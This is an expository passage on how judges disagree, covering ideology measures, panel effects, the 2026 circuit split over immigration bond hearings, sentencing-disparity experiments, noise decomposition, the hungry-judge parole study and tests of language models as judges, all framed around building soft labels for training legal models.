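Two courts could each grant half of all claims like the printer's for different reasons. On the first, each judge's decision is effectively a coin toss. On the second, half the judges always grant such claims and the other half always deny them. A reader can't tell from a single decision which court made it. Over many decisions, though, judges on the first court often contradict their own earlier rulings, while judges on the second never do. The courts also respond differently to new appointments. If these raise the share of judges on the second court who always deny from 50 to 70 percent, its soft label for the printer falls from 0.5 to 0.3. On the first court, new judges who also decide at random would leave the label at 0.5.

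Disagreements between judges often follow the judges' politics or the region where their courts sit. The simplest models of label noise don't capture these patterns, because they assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong.

### Measuring a judge's ideology

Researchers can't observe a judge's ideology directly, so they have to infer it. Fischman and Law (2009), in *What Is Judicial Ideology, and How Should We Measure It?*, compare this to finding out whether a man named David likes tofu. A researcher could infer that he probably doesn't because he lives in St. Louis, where people eat less tofu than in Tokyo, or she could track what he buys.

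The appointing president's party is a measure of the first kind. It is easy to look up and doesn't depend on the votes the researcher wants to explain. But it gives the same score to every judge appointed by that party's presidents, even those whose views differ from the party's.

Scores based on a judge's own votes capture differences between individual judges. In tests on data from the appeals courts and the Supreme Court, Fischman and Law found that such scores performed better than proxies like party. They also found that the choice of measure can significantly change how much influence ideology appears to have.

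The weakness of vote-based ideology scores is that one vote can have several explanations. Chief Justice Rehnquist was the second most conservative justice of 1953 to 1999 on one such score, yet in 2000 he wrote the opinion upholding *Miranda v. Arizona*, a landmark liberal precedent. He may have sincerely preferred that result, felt bound by precedent, or joined the majority to keep the opinion away from the liberal Justice Stevens, who would otherwise have chosen its author and might have written something bolder. His vote is scored as liberal in each case. Using the same votes both to build the score and to test whether ideology influences votes would also be circular.

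Researchers can avoid the circularity by taking a judge's ideology score from other cases, but a judge may be conservative on abortion and liberal on asylum. Fischman and Law think this is a smaller problem than it seems, because people's views on different questions tend to go together.

Even a perfect measure of ideological voting would not show that ideological votes are mistakes. The law often gives judges discretion, and a judge who always uses it to reach conservative results is voting ideologically without breaking any rule. Fischman and Law also point out that a legal method can itself be political. Justice Scalia defended reading the Constitution according to its original meaning by appealing to the proper role of judges in a democracy, so his votes could be called legal, ideological or both.

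A gap between Democratic and Republican appointees is therefore compatible with both the error reading and the underdetermination reading. To count errors, researchers would have to identify the cases in which a judge exceeded the discretion the law allowed, and they can't do that from party labels.

### How colleagues change a vote

A judge's votes also depend on who else is on the panel. Fischman and Law trace this finding to Revesz (1997), who studied environmental cases at the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., and to Cross and Tiller (1998). On a three-judge panel, a Democratic appointee tends to vote more liberally when at least one of the other judges is a Democratic appointee than when both are Republican appointees, and more liberally still when all three are Democratic appointees. Republican appointees show the same pattern in the conservative direction.

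A simple comparison of voting records therefore understates how far apart the judges' views are. On the twelve-judge court described earlier, only about a fifth of randomly drawn panels have judges from a single party, so most recorded votes would come from mixed panels, where votes reflect the judges' ideology least.

Fischman and Law list three explanations for the effect. The lone judge from the other party may act as a whistleblower and restrain the majority by threatening to expose any disregard of legal doctrine. The judges may moderate their positions out of dissent aversion. Or they may discuss the case and change their minds. Judges would vote more ideologically on one-party panels under all three explanations, so that pattern alone cannot show which is right.

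Whether a trainer should trust mixed panels more depends on which explanation is correct. If whistleblowing is the cause, one-party panels make more legal errors, which is a reason to trust mixed panels more. If the judges are only avoiding dissents, a 3–0 vote from a mixed panel hides disagreement and deserves no extra trust. If they persuade each other, the mixed panel's votes are sincere and reflect a wider range of arguments, which is also a reason to prefer them. A trainer who gives mixed panels more weight is therefore assuming that the judges are not just avoiding dissents.

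### Judge Edwards's objection

Harry Edwards, a judge on the Washington appeals court, thought research of this kind misrepresented his work. In 1985 he complained that its "disciples" seemed determined to portray judges as "knee-jerk ideologues" who ignored the law. In 1998 he disputed that ideology "broadly influences decision making". But he accepted that a judge's moral and political views unavoidably matter in some kinds of cases, so the disagreement is partly about how common those cases are.

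Patricia Wald, a judge on the same court, took a middle position in a response to Cross and Tiller. She wrote that judges' personal ideologies do sometimes affect decisions, especially in very hard cases, and doubted that this was necessarily a problem. But she rejected the assumption that judges deliberately side with the party that appointed them.

Fischman and Law concede part of the criticism, agreeing that researchers often say they are measuring ideology without defining it, and then describe as political what a lawyer would call a legal philosophy. They respond by separating the possible research questions. Studying how far outcomes depend on which judges sit requires no theory of motives, but studying whether ideology displaced the law requires a definition of ideology and a view of what the law allowed.

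Edwards's objection therefore matters less for the distribution reading than for the error reading. A trainer can include the votes of Democratic and Republican appointees in a soft label without claiming to know why they differ. But a trainer who deletes a vote as "political" makes the kind of accusation Edwards resented, and needs evidence about that case.

### How circuits come to disagree

Each regional appeals court covers a group of states called a circuit. Its precedents bind the circuit's federal district courts, where most federal lawsuits start. Judges elsewhere may find those precedents persuasive but don't have to follow them. If one appeals court answers a legal question yes and another answers no, the conflict is called a circuit split, and judges in the two circuits must give opposite answers.

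The Supreme Court can end a split by taking a case that raises the question. Congress can also rewrite the statute, or one of the appeals courts can reconsider its precedent. None of them has to act, so a split can last for years.

In a circuit split, district judges in different regions can each follow the binding law perfectly and still produce contradictory labels. This differs from the disagreement between the printer's two judges, who were applying the same test in the same legal system.

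### The conflict over bond hearings

A large circuit split opened in 2026 over whether immigrants in detention can ask for release on bond, a payment similar to bail. One section of immigration law requires the government to detain certain people who are "seeking admission" to the country. Another lets immigration judges decide whether to release people while their deportation cases continue. For decades, officials generally applied the second section to people they arrested inside the United States, including those who had crossed the border illegally.

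In July 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) issued a memo treating everyone who had entered without inspection as "seeking admission", however long ago they came. On September 5, the Board of Immigration Appeals adopted that reading in *Matter of Yajure Hurtado*. The ACLU's *Maldonado Bautista Practice Advisory Update* (2026) explains that the decision bound all immigration judges and denied them authority to consider bond for these people.

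Detainees then filed habeas corpus petitions in the federal district courts, asking judges to rule their detention unlawful. One was Ricardo Aparecido Barbosa da Cunha, a Brazilian who had crossed the border more than twenty years earlier. Talking Points Memo's *Hundreds of Judges Found Trump’s Mass Detention Scheme Unlawful* describes him as an asylum seeker with a small construction business, two children who are US citizens and no criminal record. Agents arrested him on his way to work in September 2025. A district judge ordered a bond hearing, and he was free by the end of October.

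The judges mostly disagree about what the statute means, not about facts such as Barbosa da Cunha's two decades in the country. In a similar case summarised by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, a New York judge held that "seeking admission" did not describe a man who had been living in the United States for more than two years. The opposing view is that anyone who has never been lawfully admitted is still seeking admission under the statute. The problem may resemble Hart's question of whether a rule against vehicles in the park covers roller skates, but here each reading settles the question for a whole class of people.

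The open-ended standard applies only at the bond hearing, where an immigration judge considers whether the person is likely to attend future court dates and whether they would endanger the community. A model can't learn about that standard from the case of a detainee who never gets a hearing, just as it can't learn about "well-founded fear" from a withdrawn asylum claim.

### Party and the district judges

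By early January 2026, Politico (2026) had counted 308 federal judges who had ruled against the policy and 14 who had ruled for it. President Trump had appointed 33 of the 308 and 11 of the 14. A quarter of these Trump appointees sided with the government, compared with about 1 percent of the other judges (3 of 278). Differences in caseload are unlikely to explain much of this gap, since the main question was the same for nearly every detainee.

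Even so, a prediction that a Trump appointee would rule for ICE's mass detention policy would usually have been wrong. *Our running list of judges who have ruled on ICE’s mass detention* (Cheney, 2026) includes 77 Trump appointees as of March 10, of whom 47 had ruled only against the policy, 27 had ruled only for it, and three appear on both sides. Four of the 77 sat in the Western District of Oklahoma, and they split two to two.

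Coding judges by party would hide part of the pattern. According to Cheney, appointees of every president since Ronald Reagan had overwhelmingly rejected the policy, and its supporters were mainly Trump appointees. The label "Republican" would group those supporters with judges appointed by Reagan and both Presidents Bush, so the gap between the parties would look smaller than the gap between Trump appointees and everyone else.

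Binding precedent explains little of the support for the policy among the judges on Cheney's list. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, had upheld the policy in February. But only five of the 30 Trump appointees who had ruled for the policy at least once sat in those states, and the other 25 had no such ruling to follow.

### The appeals courts

The first two appeals courts to decide the question sided with the government. A divided panel of the Fifth Circuit did so in February, as ProPublica reported, and the Eighth Circuit followed on March 25. In January, a forecaster who treated the district judges as a sample would have given the government about a 4 percent chance of winning before any new judge.

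The government then lost in one circuit after another. The Second Circuit ruled for Barbosa da Cunha on April 28, which created the split. In July, a Trump appointee joined another ruling against the policy (Boggs, 2026, *Trump-appointed judge joins ruling against migrant detention policy*). The Fourth Circuit's 2–1 decision on September 10 was the government's ninth straight appellate defeat, by Raw Story's count (*'Shameful and abhorrent'*, 2026).

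By October, eleven circuits had ruled, nine of them against the government, according to WSVN's *Supreme Court grants review of Trump administration’s mandatory detention policy for immigrants* (2026). The government's lawyers complained of an "unworkable patchwork", in which the same kind of person gets a bond hearing in some circuits and mandatory detention in others. The Supreme Court's docket shows that the justices agreed on October 1 to review the Second Circuit's decision, as *Rhoney v. Barbosa da Cunha*. The case was still undecided in mid-October.

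Even with only eleven courts involved, the number of splits depends on how one divides the legal questions. The Fifth Circuit accepted the government's reading of the statute in February. But on July 2 another Fifth Circuit panel held, 2–1, that the Constitution required a bond hearing within 90 days or release. The court later vacated that decision and planned to reconsider the case in September, according to Working Immigrants' *Great majority of court decisions rule against the government* (2026). A researcher who asks whether the government may deny bond hearings would count one conflict, while one who separates the statute from the Constitution might count two. The second researcher would also have had to switch the Fifth Circuit's side on the constitutional question and then switch it back within a few months.

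### Four soft labels for one question

Suppose a trainer wants a soft label for the proposition that the policy is unlawful. The answer depends on what the trainer counts:

| Unit counted | Against the policy | For the policy | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits, October 2026 | 9 | 2 | 0.82 |
| Rulings, July 2026 | about 15,000 | about 2,200 | 0.87 |
| Judges, July 2026 | 464 | 54 | 0.90 |
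| Trump appointees, March 2026 (three counted on both sides) | 50 | 30 | 0.63 |

The July figures are from Politico, as quoted by Working Immigrants. Counting rulings makes the evidence look much larger than it is. The 518 judges issued an average of about 33 rulings each, and a judge who has settled on a reading of the statute will normally repeat it in the next case. The rulings for the government also came mostly from a few courts and a small group of judges.

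Many of the rulings may not answer the statutory question. Villagran (2026), in *ICE Says It Can Detain Immigrants as Long as It Wants*, reports that more than 500 judges had ruled against the government in about 20,000 mandatory detention cases. Talking Points Memo cites a Politico tally of at least 24,100 rulings on immigration detention, of which the government lost more than 85 percent, or roughly 20,500. Only two-thirds of those losses concerned the mandatory detention rule. The totals of 20,000 and 20,500 are close enough that they may describe the same rulings, in which case about a third of Villagran's 20,000 were decided on other grounds.

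None of the four soft labels matches the law in any jurisdiction. A model that gave every detainee a 0.82 chance of being entitled to a hearing would underestimate the chance in the nine circuits that require one and greatly overestimate it in Texas. Given the deciding court, the model could predict close to 1 in New York and close to 0 in Texas. Most of the conflict between the labels would then disappear, and no one would have to decide which circuit had read the statute correctly.

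### Recording the court and the date

The model needs the deciding court as an input, since a detainee's home can be a misleading substitute. Agents arrested Barbosa da Cunha in Massachusetts, which is in the First Circuit, but a judge in western New York, which is in the Second Circuit, decided his petition. The government can move detainees between states, so the cases of two neighbours arrested on the same day could end up with opposite labels.

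The date of a decision also matters, as it did for asylum and sentencing. According to *The secret habeas files* (2026), from the Minnesota think tank American Experiment, more than 90 percent of detainees' petitions in the state reportedly succeeded at the height of an enforcement operation there. After the Eighth Circuit's ruling in March, fewer than half did. The operation had passed its peak by then, so the mix of cases may also have changed.

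The Tenth Circuit, which covers Oklahoma, instead rejected the policy after Cheney compiled the March list. Two of the four Trump appointees in the Western District of Oklahoma had already rejected it. All four had been free to interpret the statute for themselves until the appeals court ruled. After that, any new decision of theirs adopting the government's reading would have been an error under the circuit's law.

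In a circuit split, a "correct" decision can mean one that follows binding precedent or one that reads the statute correctly. A Texas judge who denies a hearing because Fifth Circuit precedent requires it has decided correctly as a district judge, even if the Fifth Circuit misread the statute. A model meant to predict or assist decisions in Texas should learn that answer. But if the goal is to determine what Congress enacted, the label needs to be based on a legal argument about the words "seeking admission", because a nine-to-two split among the circuits doesn't establish which reading is right.

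The Supreme Court's decision will change many of these labels at once, because US courts treat the Court's reading of a statute as what the statute meant all along. If the justices side with the government, more than 13,000 rulings for detainees will turn out to be based on a misreading of the law, although some may still stand on constitutional grounds. If they side with Barbosa da Cunha, the mistaken rulings will be those for the government, concentrated in Texas and the other states of the Fifth and Eighth Circuits. Either way, the errors would not be random, and collecting more rulings from the circuits that were wrong would only repeat them.

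## Experiments that give many judges the same case

Decision rates give only a range for how often judges disagree, and judges on a panel talk to each other before they rule. Researchers can avoid both problems by sending many judges the same file and asking each to decide it alone. Any difference in the answers must come from the judges. If 50 judges read the printer's file and 35 grant her asylum, a trainer can directly estimate the soft label for her case.

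Much of this research concerns criminal sentences, where the answer is an amount of punishment as well as a yes or no.

### Fifty judges and twenty files

In 1974 the federal trial judges of the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, ran this experiment on themselves. *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) describes the results. Fifty judges received five presentence reports a week for six weeks. Probation officers write these reports about convicted defendants. The first twenty came from real cases, with names and places changed, and the researchers chose them to resemble the courts' ordinary work.

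The table lists sentences for four of the twenty cases. These are prison terms unless otherwise noted, and the table omits fines and any probation added to a prison term.

| Offence | Most lenient | Sixth most lenient | Median | Sixth most severe | Most severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years |
| Bank robbery | 5 years | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years | 18 years |
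| Theft from interstate commerce | 4 years' probation | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years | 7½ years |
| Transporting stolen securities | 1 year's probation | 2 years' probation | 3 years' probation | 6 months | 3 years |

A few eccentric judges cannot explain these ranges, because the gaps remain large even without the five harshest and five most lenient sentences in each case. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the defendant should go to prison. Parole would have reduced some of the differences in time served, but it couldn't help a defendant who went to prison when another judge would have ordered probation.

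Only three of the fifty judges were consistently severe or consistently lenient. Partridge and Eldridge ranked the sentences in thirteen of the cases from 1 (most severe) to 50 (most lenient) and averaged each judge's ranks. Twenty-nine judges had averages within three places of the middle, but 26 of them were among the ten most severe judges in at least one case and among the ten most lenient in another. This is compatible with the stable differences in severity that Anderson and colleagues found in real caseloads, since a judge's average over hundreds of cases can be steady even when their position in any one case is hard to predict.

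Experienced judges did not agree with each other more than newer judges did. Regular discussion did not lead to more agreement either. Judges in Brooklyn's federal district normally consulted two colleagues before each sentence, but they still differed widely when they sentenced these files alone.

Partridge and Eldridge wrote that each judge might have a rational and consistent explanation for all thirteen sentences, but that there would have to be several different explanations. If these labels were pooled as training data, they might therefore reflect several coherent approaches to sentencing rather than one approach applied with random mistakes.

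### Two hundred judges and sixteen cards

The first national survey of this kind used much shorter cases. For *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981), interviewers visited 264 federal trial judges in late 1979 and asked them to sentence sixteen imaginary offenders. The main analysis covers 208 of the judges. Each card gave seven facts about one offender. One card described a bank robber aged 18 to 24 with no criminal record, who followed the lead of others and pleaded guilty. At least one victim was seriously injured, and the robbers took less than $1,000.

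The average prison term was seven years. *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’* (Kahneman, 2021) reports that the sentences two randomly chosen judges gave the same offender differed by more than 3.5 years on average. All the judges agreed on prison in only three of the sixteen cases, according to UChicago News.

Clancy and colleagues had balanced the facts across the cards, so they could estimate how much each fact mattered. Differences between the cases explained 45 percent of the variation in prison terms, and differences in the judges' overall severity explained another 21 percent. The remaining 34 percent came from interactions, mostly because judges reacted differently to the same fact. For example, the gap between sentences for robbery and fraud was much larger for some judges than for others. These differing reactions to single facts accounted for 22.8 percent of the total variation,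 slightly more than overall severity. For fines, the case explained only 4 percent of the variation and the judge's general tendency explained 38 percent.

The interviewers also asked each judge to name the main goal of four of their sentences. The options were deterring other people, deterring this offender, rehabilitation, retribution and incapacitation (preventing crimes by locking the offender up). In most of the sixteen cases, no goal had a majority. Judges who chose incapacitation often gave the longest prison terms, and those who chose rehabilitation often gave the shortest. They named the goal only after choosing the sentence, so some may have been rationalising. But if the goals did influence the sentences, this disagreement fits the underdetermination reading better than the error reading, because before the sentencing guidelines, judges with different goals could give very different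 sentences without misreading the law.

### Whether paper cases exaggerate disagreement

The judges in these experiments may have taken less care than usual because no one would go to prison as a result. Partridge and Eldridge noticed that a few of their judges' sentences were unlawful. They looked separately at eight common types of case and at judges with more than five years' experience, who should have needed less thought to give their usual sentence. The spread of sentences was about the same as in the full study.

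The judges also never met the defendants or heard from their lawyers. Partridge and Eldridge argue that a meeting would have changed individual sentences but probably not the amount of disagreement, since there is little reason to expect it to make harsh judges more lenient and lenient judges harsher. They point out that an experiment can also understate disagreement, because every judge here read the same report, while in real life two probation officers might describe the same defendant differently.

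Results from the short cards that Clancy and colleagues used are more open to doubt, because judges given only seven facts may imagine the rest differently. Andrzej Uhl, a criminologist at Cambridge, calls answers to such questions "cheap talk", according to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology.

Poland's examination for judicial candidates provides a better test. *Noise in judicial decision-making* (Uhl and Pickett, 2025) analyses the answers of 232 candidates who had 390 minutes to read a court file of more than 100 pages, sentence the defendant and justify the decision in writing. The exam results affected the candidates' careers. Even so, 54 percent gave a suspended prison sentence, 30 percent community service, 9 percent immediate imprisonment and 5 percent a fine. Candidates who chose the same type of punishment often disagreed about the amount.

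Short descriptions and careless answers therefore cannot explain all the disagreement in the American surveys. However, the Polish candidates were at the start of their careers, and their decisions affected themselves but not a defendant. Practising judges who had heard both sides argue might have agreed more.

### Bias and three kinds of noise

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book *Noise* (2021) uses the American surveys to argue that organisations pay too much attention to bias and too little to scattered judgments. The argument relies on a standard identity in statistics:

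mean squared error = bias² + noise²

For a single case, bias is the gap between the judges' average answer and the correct one, and noise is the standard deviation of their answers around that average. The same arithmetic works for yes-or-no decisions if a grant counts as 1 and a denial as 0. If seven of ten judges would grant the printer's claim, the average is 0.7 and noise² is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, whichever answer is correct. If the law requires a grant, bias² is 0.3² = 0.09, and adding noise² gives 0.30, the share of judges who got it wrong. If the law requires a denial, bias² is 0.7² = 0.49 and the total is 0.70.

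Slides published by the National Academies divide noise into three types. *Level noise* occurs because some judges are harsher overall than others. *Pattern noise* occurs because judges respond differently to particular crimes and defendants. *Occasion noise* occurs when the same judge would decide the same case differently on another day. In this invented example, three judges sentence the same three offenders, and the numbers are years in prison:

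| | Robbery | Fraud | Drugs | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge F | 11 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Judge G | 6 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Judge H | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| **Case average** | **8** | **4** | **6** | **6** |

Noise² for the whole table, the average squared distance between each sentence and its case average, is 30/9, or 3.33. The judges' averages are 1 year above, equal to, and 1 year below the overall average, so level noise² is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67.

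The rest is pattern noise. Judge F is generally a year harsher than average, so we would expect F to give 9 years for the robbery, but F gives 11. F's general severity doesn't explain the remainder of 2 years. In the fraud case, F is 2 years more lenient than expected. Squaring and averaging all nine of these remainders gives 2.67, and 0.67 + 2.67 = 3.33 after rounding. Like most of the Second Circuit judges, these three have similar averages, but their order of severity changes from case to case. Pattern noise is also the largest of the three types, according to the slides.

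Some of what looks like pattern noise may be occasion noise. Judge G gave the drug offender 8 years, 2 more than the average. If G would have given 6 on any other day, those 2 years reflect the day rather than a settled view about drug crime. To find out, researchers would need G to sentence the same file twice, without remembering the first answer. Neither American survey measured occasion noise. Field studies test for it in real decisions by examining the effects of mood, hunger and case order.

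The identity assumes that each case has a correct answer. Suppose the correct sentences in the table are 6, 2 and 4 years. The judges are 2 years too harsh on average, and mean squared error is 4 + 3.33 = 7.33. If the law instead allows anything from 3 to 12 years for each crime and leaves the choice to the judge, all nine sentences are lawful and none is an error, yet noise² is still 3.33. To show that noise is error, researchers must therefore assume that a correct answer exists, although they can measure noise without knowing what that answer is.

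Kahneman and his co-authors also object to noise because it is unfair when two people who did the same thing receive very different punishments. This objection holds even if no single punishment is correct. It is a good reason to want more consistent courts, but a trainer can't use it to decide which labels to keep.

### Precedent, sympathy, politics and dice

Researchers can investigate the causes of disagreement by changing one fact in a file and randomly assigning judges to each version. Partridge and Eldridge did this with ten additional files. In one, half the judges read that the defendant had pleaded guilty and half read that the defendant had been convicted at trial. The judges disagreed about how to treat some of the facts tested, such as heroin addiction, but settling those disagreements would have narrowed the range of sentences only a little.

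*Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) reports an experiment on whether judges follow precedent. US federal judges had up to 55 minutes to decide an appeal in an international war crimes case, using written arguments from both sides. The experiment varied whether a precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the defendant's legally irrelevant personal characteristics changed the share of judges who upheld the conviction by 45 percentage points. Yet the judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy, and did not mention those characteristics.

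The 2016 experiment divided only 31 judges among four versions of the case, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of precedent. Spamann, Klöhn, Jamin and colleagues (2021) therefore ran a larger experiment, *Judges in the Lab*, with 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. The effect of precedent was again barely detectable, and they estimated that it was smaller than that of the defendant's characteristics. A model trained on the reasons judges gave in the 2016 opinions would learn that precedent and policy explained the results, although that year's experiment suggests that sympathy did.

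Judges seem to resist some influences better than others. In *'Ideology' or 'Situation Sense'?*, Kahan, Hoffman, Evans and colleagues (2016) gave problems of statutory interpretation to 253 judges and 800 members of the public. In one problem, participants decided whether leaving reusable water containers in a desert wildlife refuge counted as littering. Some read that the containers were for migrants crossing the border, and others that they belonged to workers building a border fence. The public's answers followed their cultural values but the judges' did not, even though the judges were just as divided on issues such as climate change.

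The gap between Trump appointees and other judges over bond hearings is compatible with this result. The politics in Kahan's problem came from a detail that had nothing to do with the meaning of "litter". In the detention cases, the legal question was whether a contested government policy could stand, so a judge's views about the statute were harder to separate from their views about immigration. The experiment shows that judges can ignore an irrelevant political cue, but it doesn't show that politics never affects how they read a statute.

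Numbers can influence legal professionals' sentencing decisions even when they believe the numbers are random. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), in *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences*, had German legal professionals roll a pair of dice, loaded to total either 3 or 9, before choosing a sentence for a shoplifter. Participants who rolled a 3 gave about five months on average, and those who rolled a 9 gave about eight.

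A dice roll is not a reason for a longer sentence under any legal theory, so disagreement caused by the dice is not evidence that the law leaves the case open. But the longer and shorter sentences might both be lawful. An experiment can show that something irrelevant influenced a decision without showing that the decision was wrong. For example, a judge who upheld the war crimes conviction out of dislike for the defendant might still have reached the right result.

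### Language models in the judges' place

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated the 2016 war crimes experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, and the defendant's personal qualities did not. Law students had behaved the same way in an earlier version of the experiment, while the federal judges had done the opposite. Posner and Saran tried different prompts to make the model decide more like the judges, without success.

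Posner and Saran describe the model as a formalist because it decided by legal rules rather than by sympathy or other considerations outside those rules. It followed the law more accurately than the judges did, but Posner and Saran leave open whether this made it a better judge. They note that most people would not consider the students qualified for the job. They think the answer may depend less on progress in AI than on old disagreements about what judges are supposed to do.

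It is also easier for a single model to be consistent than for a group of judges. Running one model many times is like asking one judge to decide the same case on many different days, so it mainly measures occasion noise. A model with no occasion noise could still be wrong every time. And the precedent in the war crimes case was weak, so a judge who declined to follow it had not necessarily made a legal error.

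*Silicon Formalism* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, deals more directly with legal standards. It repeated an experiment in which judges applied either a rule or a standard to decide which state's law governed a lawsuit. The judges followed the law somewhat more often under the rule, but the difference was not statistically significant. A newer GPT model made no errors under either. To count errors, the researchers had to treat one answer as correct even under the standard, so the model's perfect score shows that it can apply a standard when the answer is settled, but the printer's case has no agreed answer.

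Models can also be scored against the average of the judges' sentences. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) acknowledges that the correct sentence is unknown and uses this average as its benchmark. Every model it tested came closer to the average than the judges did, and the paper suggests that models can therefore sentence more accurately than judges.

This argument works for a model that always gives exactly the average sentence. Such a model has the same bias as the judges and no noise, so its mean squared error is lower than theirs whatever the correct sentence is. The argument can fail for a model that is only close to the average. Suppose the judges average 4 years with a standard deviation of 2, and the correct sentence is 1 year. Their mean squared error is 3² + 2² = 13. A model that always gives 5 years is only 1 year from the judges' average, but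 its squared error is 4² = 16. On the distribution reading, even a model that always gives the average fails, because it reproduces none of the judges' disagreement.

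## Hungry judges and other extraneous influences

In the dice experiment, an irrelevant number changed the sentences that legal professionals chose for an imaginary shoplifter. Researchers have looked for similar influences in real courts, including meal breaks, hot weather and football results. None of these bears on whether a prisoner deserves parole or a refugee's fear is well founded, so a trainer has no reason to want a model to learn their effects, however one interprets judicial disagreement. They are the clearest candidates for true noise in legal labels. The size of their effects is uncertain, because some of the most striking estimates have shrunk or disappeared when other researchers checked them.

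### Parole rulings before and after meals

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) studied 1,112 rulings by two Israeli parole boards, which handled about 40 percent of the country's parole requests. On each board, a criminologist and a social worker advised a judge. The data cover eight judges on 50 days. On an average day, a judge heard about 23 cases, at roughly six minutes each, and took two meal breaks, which divided the day into three sessions.

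At the start of a session, judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65 percent of the time. The rate fell to nearly zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65 percent after the break. All eight judges ruled favourably more often at the start of a session than at the end. The pattern remained after adjusting for the seriousness of the crime, the time served, earlier prison terms and whether the prisoner had a rehabilitation programme to go to.

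Danziger and colleagues suggest that repeated decisions tire judges, who then choose the easier option of leaving things as they are. Refusals do seem to take less work. They took 5.21 minutes on average, compared with 7.37 for favourable rulings, and their written decisions were about half as long. But the researchers had no direct measure of fatigue and could not separate the effect of eating from that of resting.

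Postponements, usually for about a month, made up nearly half of the "refusals" and about 31 percent of all rulings. A judge who postpones a case has not decided that the prisoner should stay in prison, so "denied" would be a misleading label for many of the refusals even if the fatigue explanation is right.

Danziger and colleagues also write that their findings support the view that the law is indeterminate. That doesn't follow, just as it didn't for the dice, because a tired judge can make a mistake even when the law is settled.

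### The order of the cases

The fatigue explanation assumes that strong and weak cases were spread evenly over each session. Danziger and colleagues argued that they were, because the order of cases depended on when the prisoners' lawyers arrived, and judges chose when to take a break without knowing anything about the next case.

Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard disputed this in a letter to the same journal, after interviewing people involved in the hearings. *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) describes the exchange. According to the letter, the boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in each session. These prisoners made up about a third of the cases and won 15 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for those with a lawyer. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard also suspected that lawyers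 with several clients presented their strongest cases first.

Danziger and colleagues replied that case order and meal breaks still predicted the rulings after they adjusted for legal representation. They did not report whether this adjustment made the effect smaller. They also said the cases were not grouped by prison, but they could show this for only five of the 50 days.

Legal representation cannot explain the whole pattern. Even if every session had started with only represented prisoners and ended with only unrepresented ones, the success rate would have fallen from 35 to 15 percent, about a third of the actual fall.

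### A judge who never gets tired

Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed that sensible time management could produce much of the decline, even with cases in random order. Glöckner simulated a judge who never tires and makes no mistakes:

1. The computer generates 10,000 cases in random order. As in the real data, 36 percent of them deserve a favourable ruling.
2. It gives each case a length, which varies at random but is longer on average for favourable rulings, as Danziger and colleagues found.
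3. The judge works for up to 60 minutes. If the next case would run past the limit, she takes her break and hears that case first when she returns.

With 15 minutes left, almost any case fits. With five minutes left, only 12 percent of the favourable cases still fit, compared with 46 percent of the unfavourable ones. The favourable share of the cases she can still hear is therefore

(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) = 13 percent

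If a judge puts off a case until after a break, that case is more likely than usual to end in a favourable ruling, because favourable rulings take longer. The success rate therefore jumps after the break, even if every prisoner gets the right ruling.

These percentages depend on how much case lengths vary. Glöckner used a standard deviation of two minutes instead of the real figure of about five, which would have given many cases a negative length. A second version, with a skewed distribution that avoids this problem, also produced a steep decline.

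The simulated judge needs some idea of how long the next case will take, though a glance at the thickness of the file might be enough. When Glöckner removed this foresight, the decline disappeared. A smaller decline of roughly 15 percentage points returned when successive rulings were slightly correlated and Glöckner dropped the last 5 percent of each session, as Danziger and colleagues had done for their graph. The case that uses up the remaining time tends to be long and therefore to end in a favourable ruling, so dropping it removes favourable rulings from the end of the session.

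Glöckner estimates that time management could explain 15 to 45 points of the fall, which leaves at least 20 points for other causes. Time management also doesn't easily explain the high success rate first thing in the morning, since judges are unlikely to hold a case over to another day. Other researchers cannot reanalyse the rulings to settle the question, because the people who gave Danziger and colleagues access did not allow them to share the data.

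The size of the fall is another reason to doubt that fatigue caused all of it. Psychologists often measure an effect by Cohen's *d*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. Glöckner calculates that a fall from 65 to 5 percent is equivalent to a *d* of about 2. The psychologist Lakens points out that this is as large as the difference in height between 21-year-old Dutch men and women, about 13 centimetres. He argues that if hunger affected people that strongly, doctors would not schedule surgery just before lunch and driving at that time would be illegal. Glöckner also cites a joint test of mental fatigue by 23 laboratories, which found a *d* of only 0.04. These comparisons make a huge fatigue effect very unlikely, but they do not rule out a small one.

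Whether to remove the late refusals from training data depends on what explains them. If fatigue caused them, many are errors, and removing them would improve the labels. If they came late because short cases fit into the remaining time, they are as sound as the early ones. Removing them would leave too high a share of favourable rulings in the data, and the model would learn to predict such rulings too often.

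### Later cases in other courts

Hemrajani and Hobert (2024), in *The Effects of Decision Fatigue on Judicial Behavior*, found a more modest decline in the traffic courts of Pulaski County, Arkansas. They studied arraignments, the first hearings at which drivers answer the charges, in cases that ended in 2019 and 2020. The median arraignment took about a minute in the session they watched. They estimate that the share of charges dismissed fell from around 30 percent at the start of a session to under 18 percent at the end. They found no such decline at trials, which take an hour or two, and no effect on the size of fines.

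Court staff told Hemrajani and Hobert that the order of the cases was random, but the cases came up in the order clerks had processed them, and the researchers could not control that order. They also could not distinguish fatigue from other causes, such as an informal quota for dismissals. The effect on labels is limited because a driver whose charge is not dismissed at arraignment can still contest it at trial.

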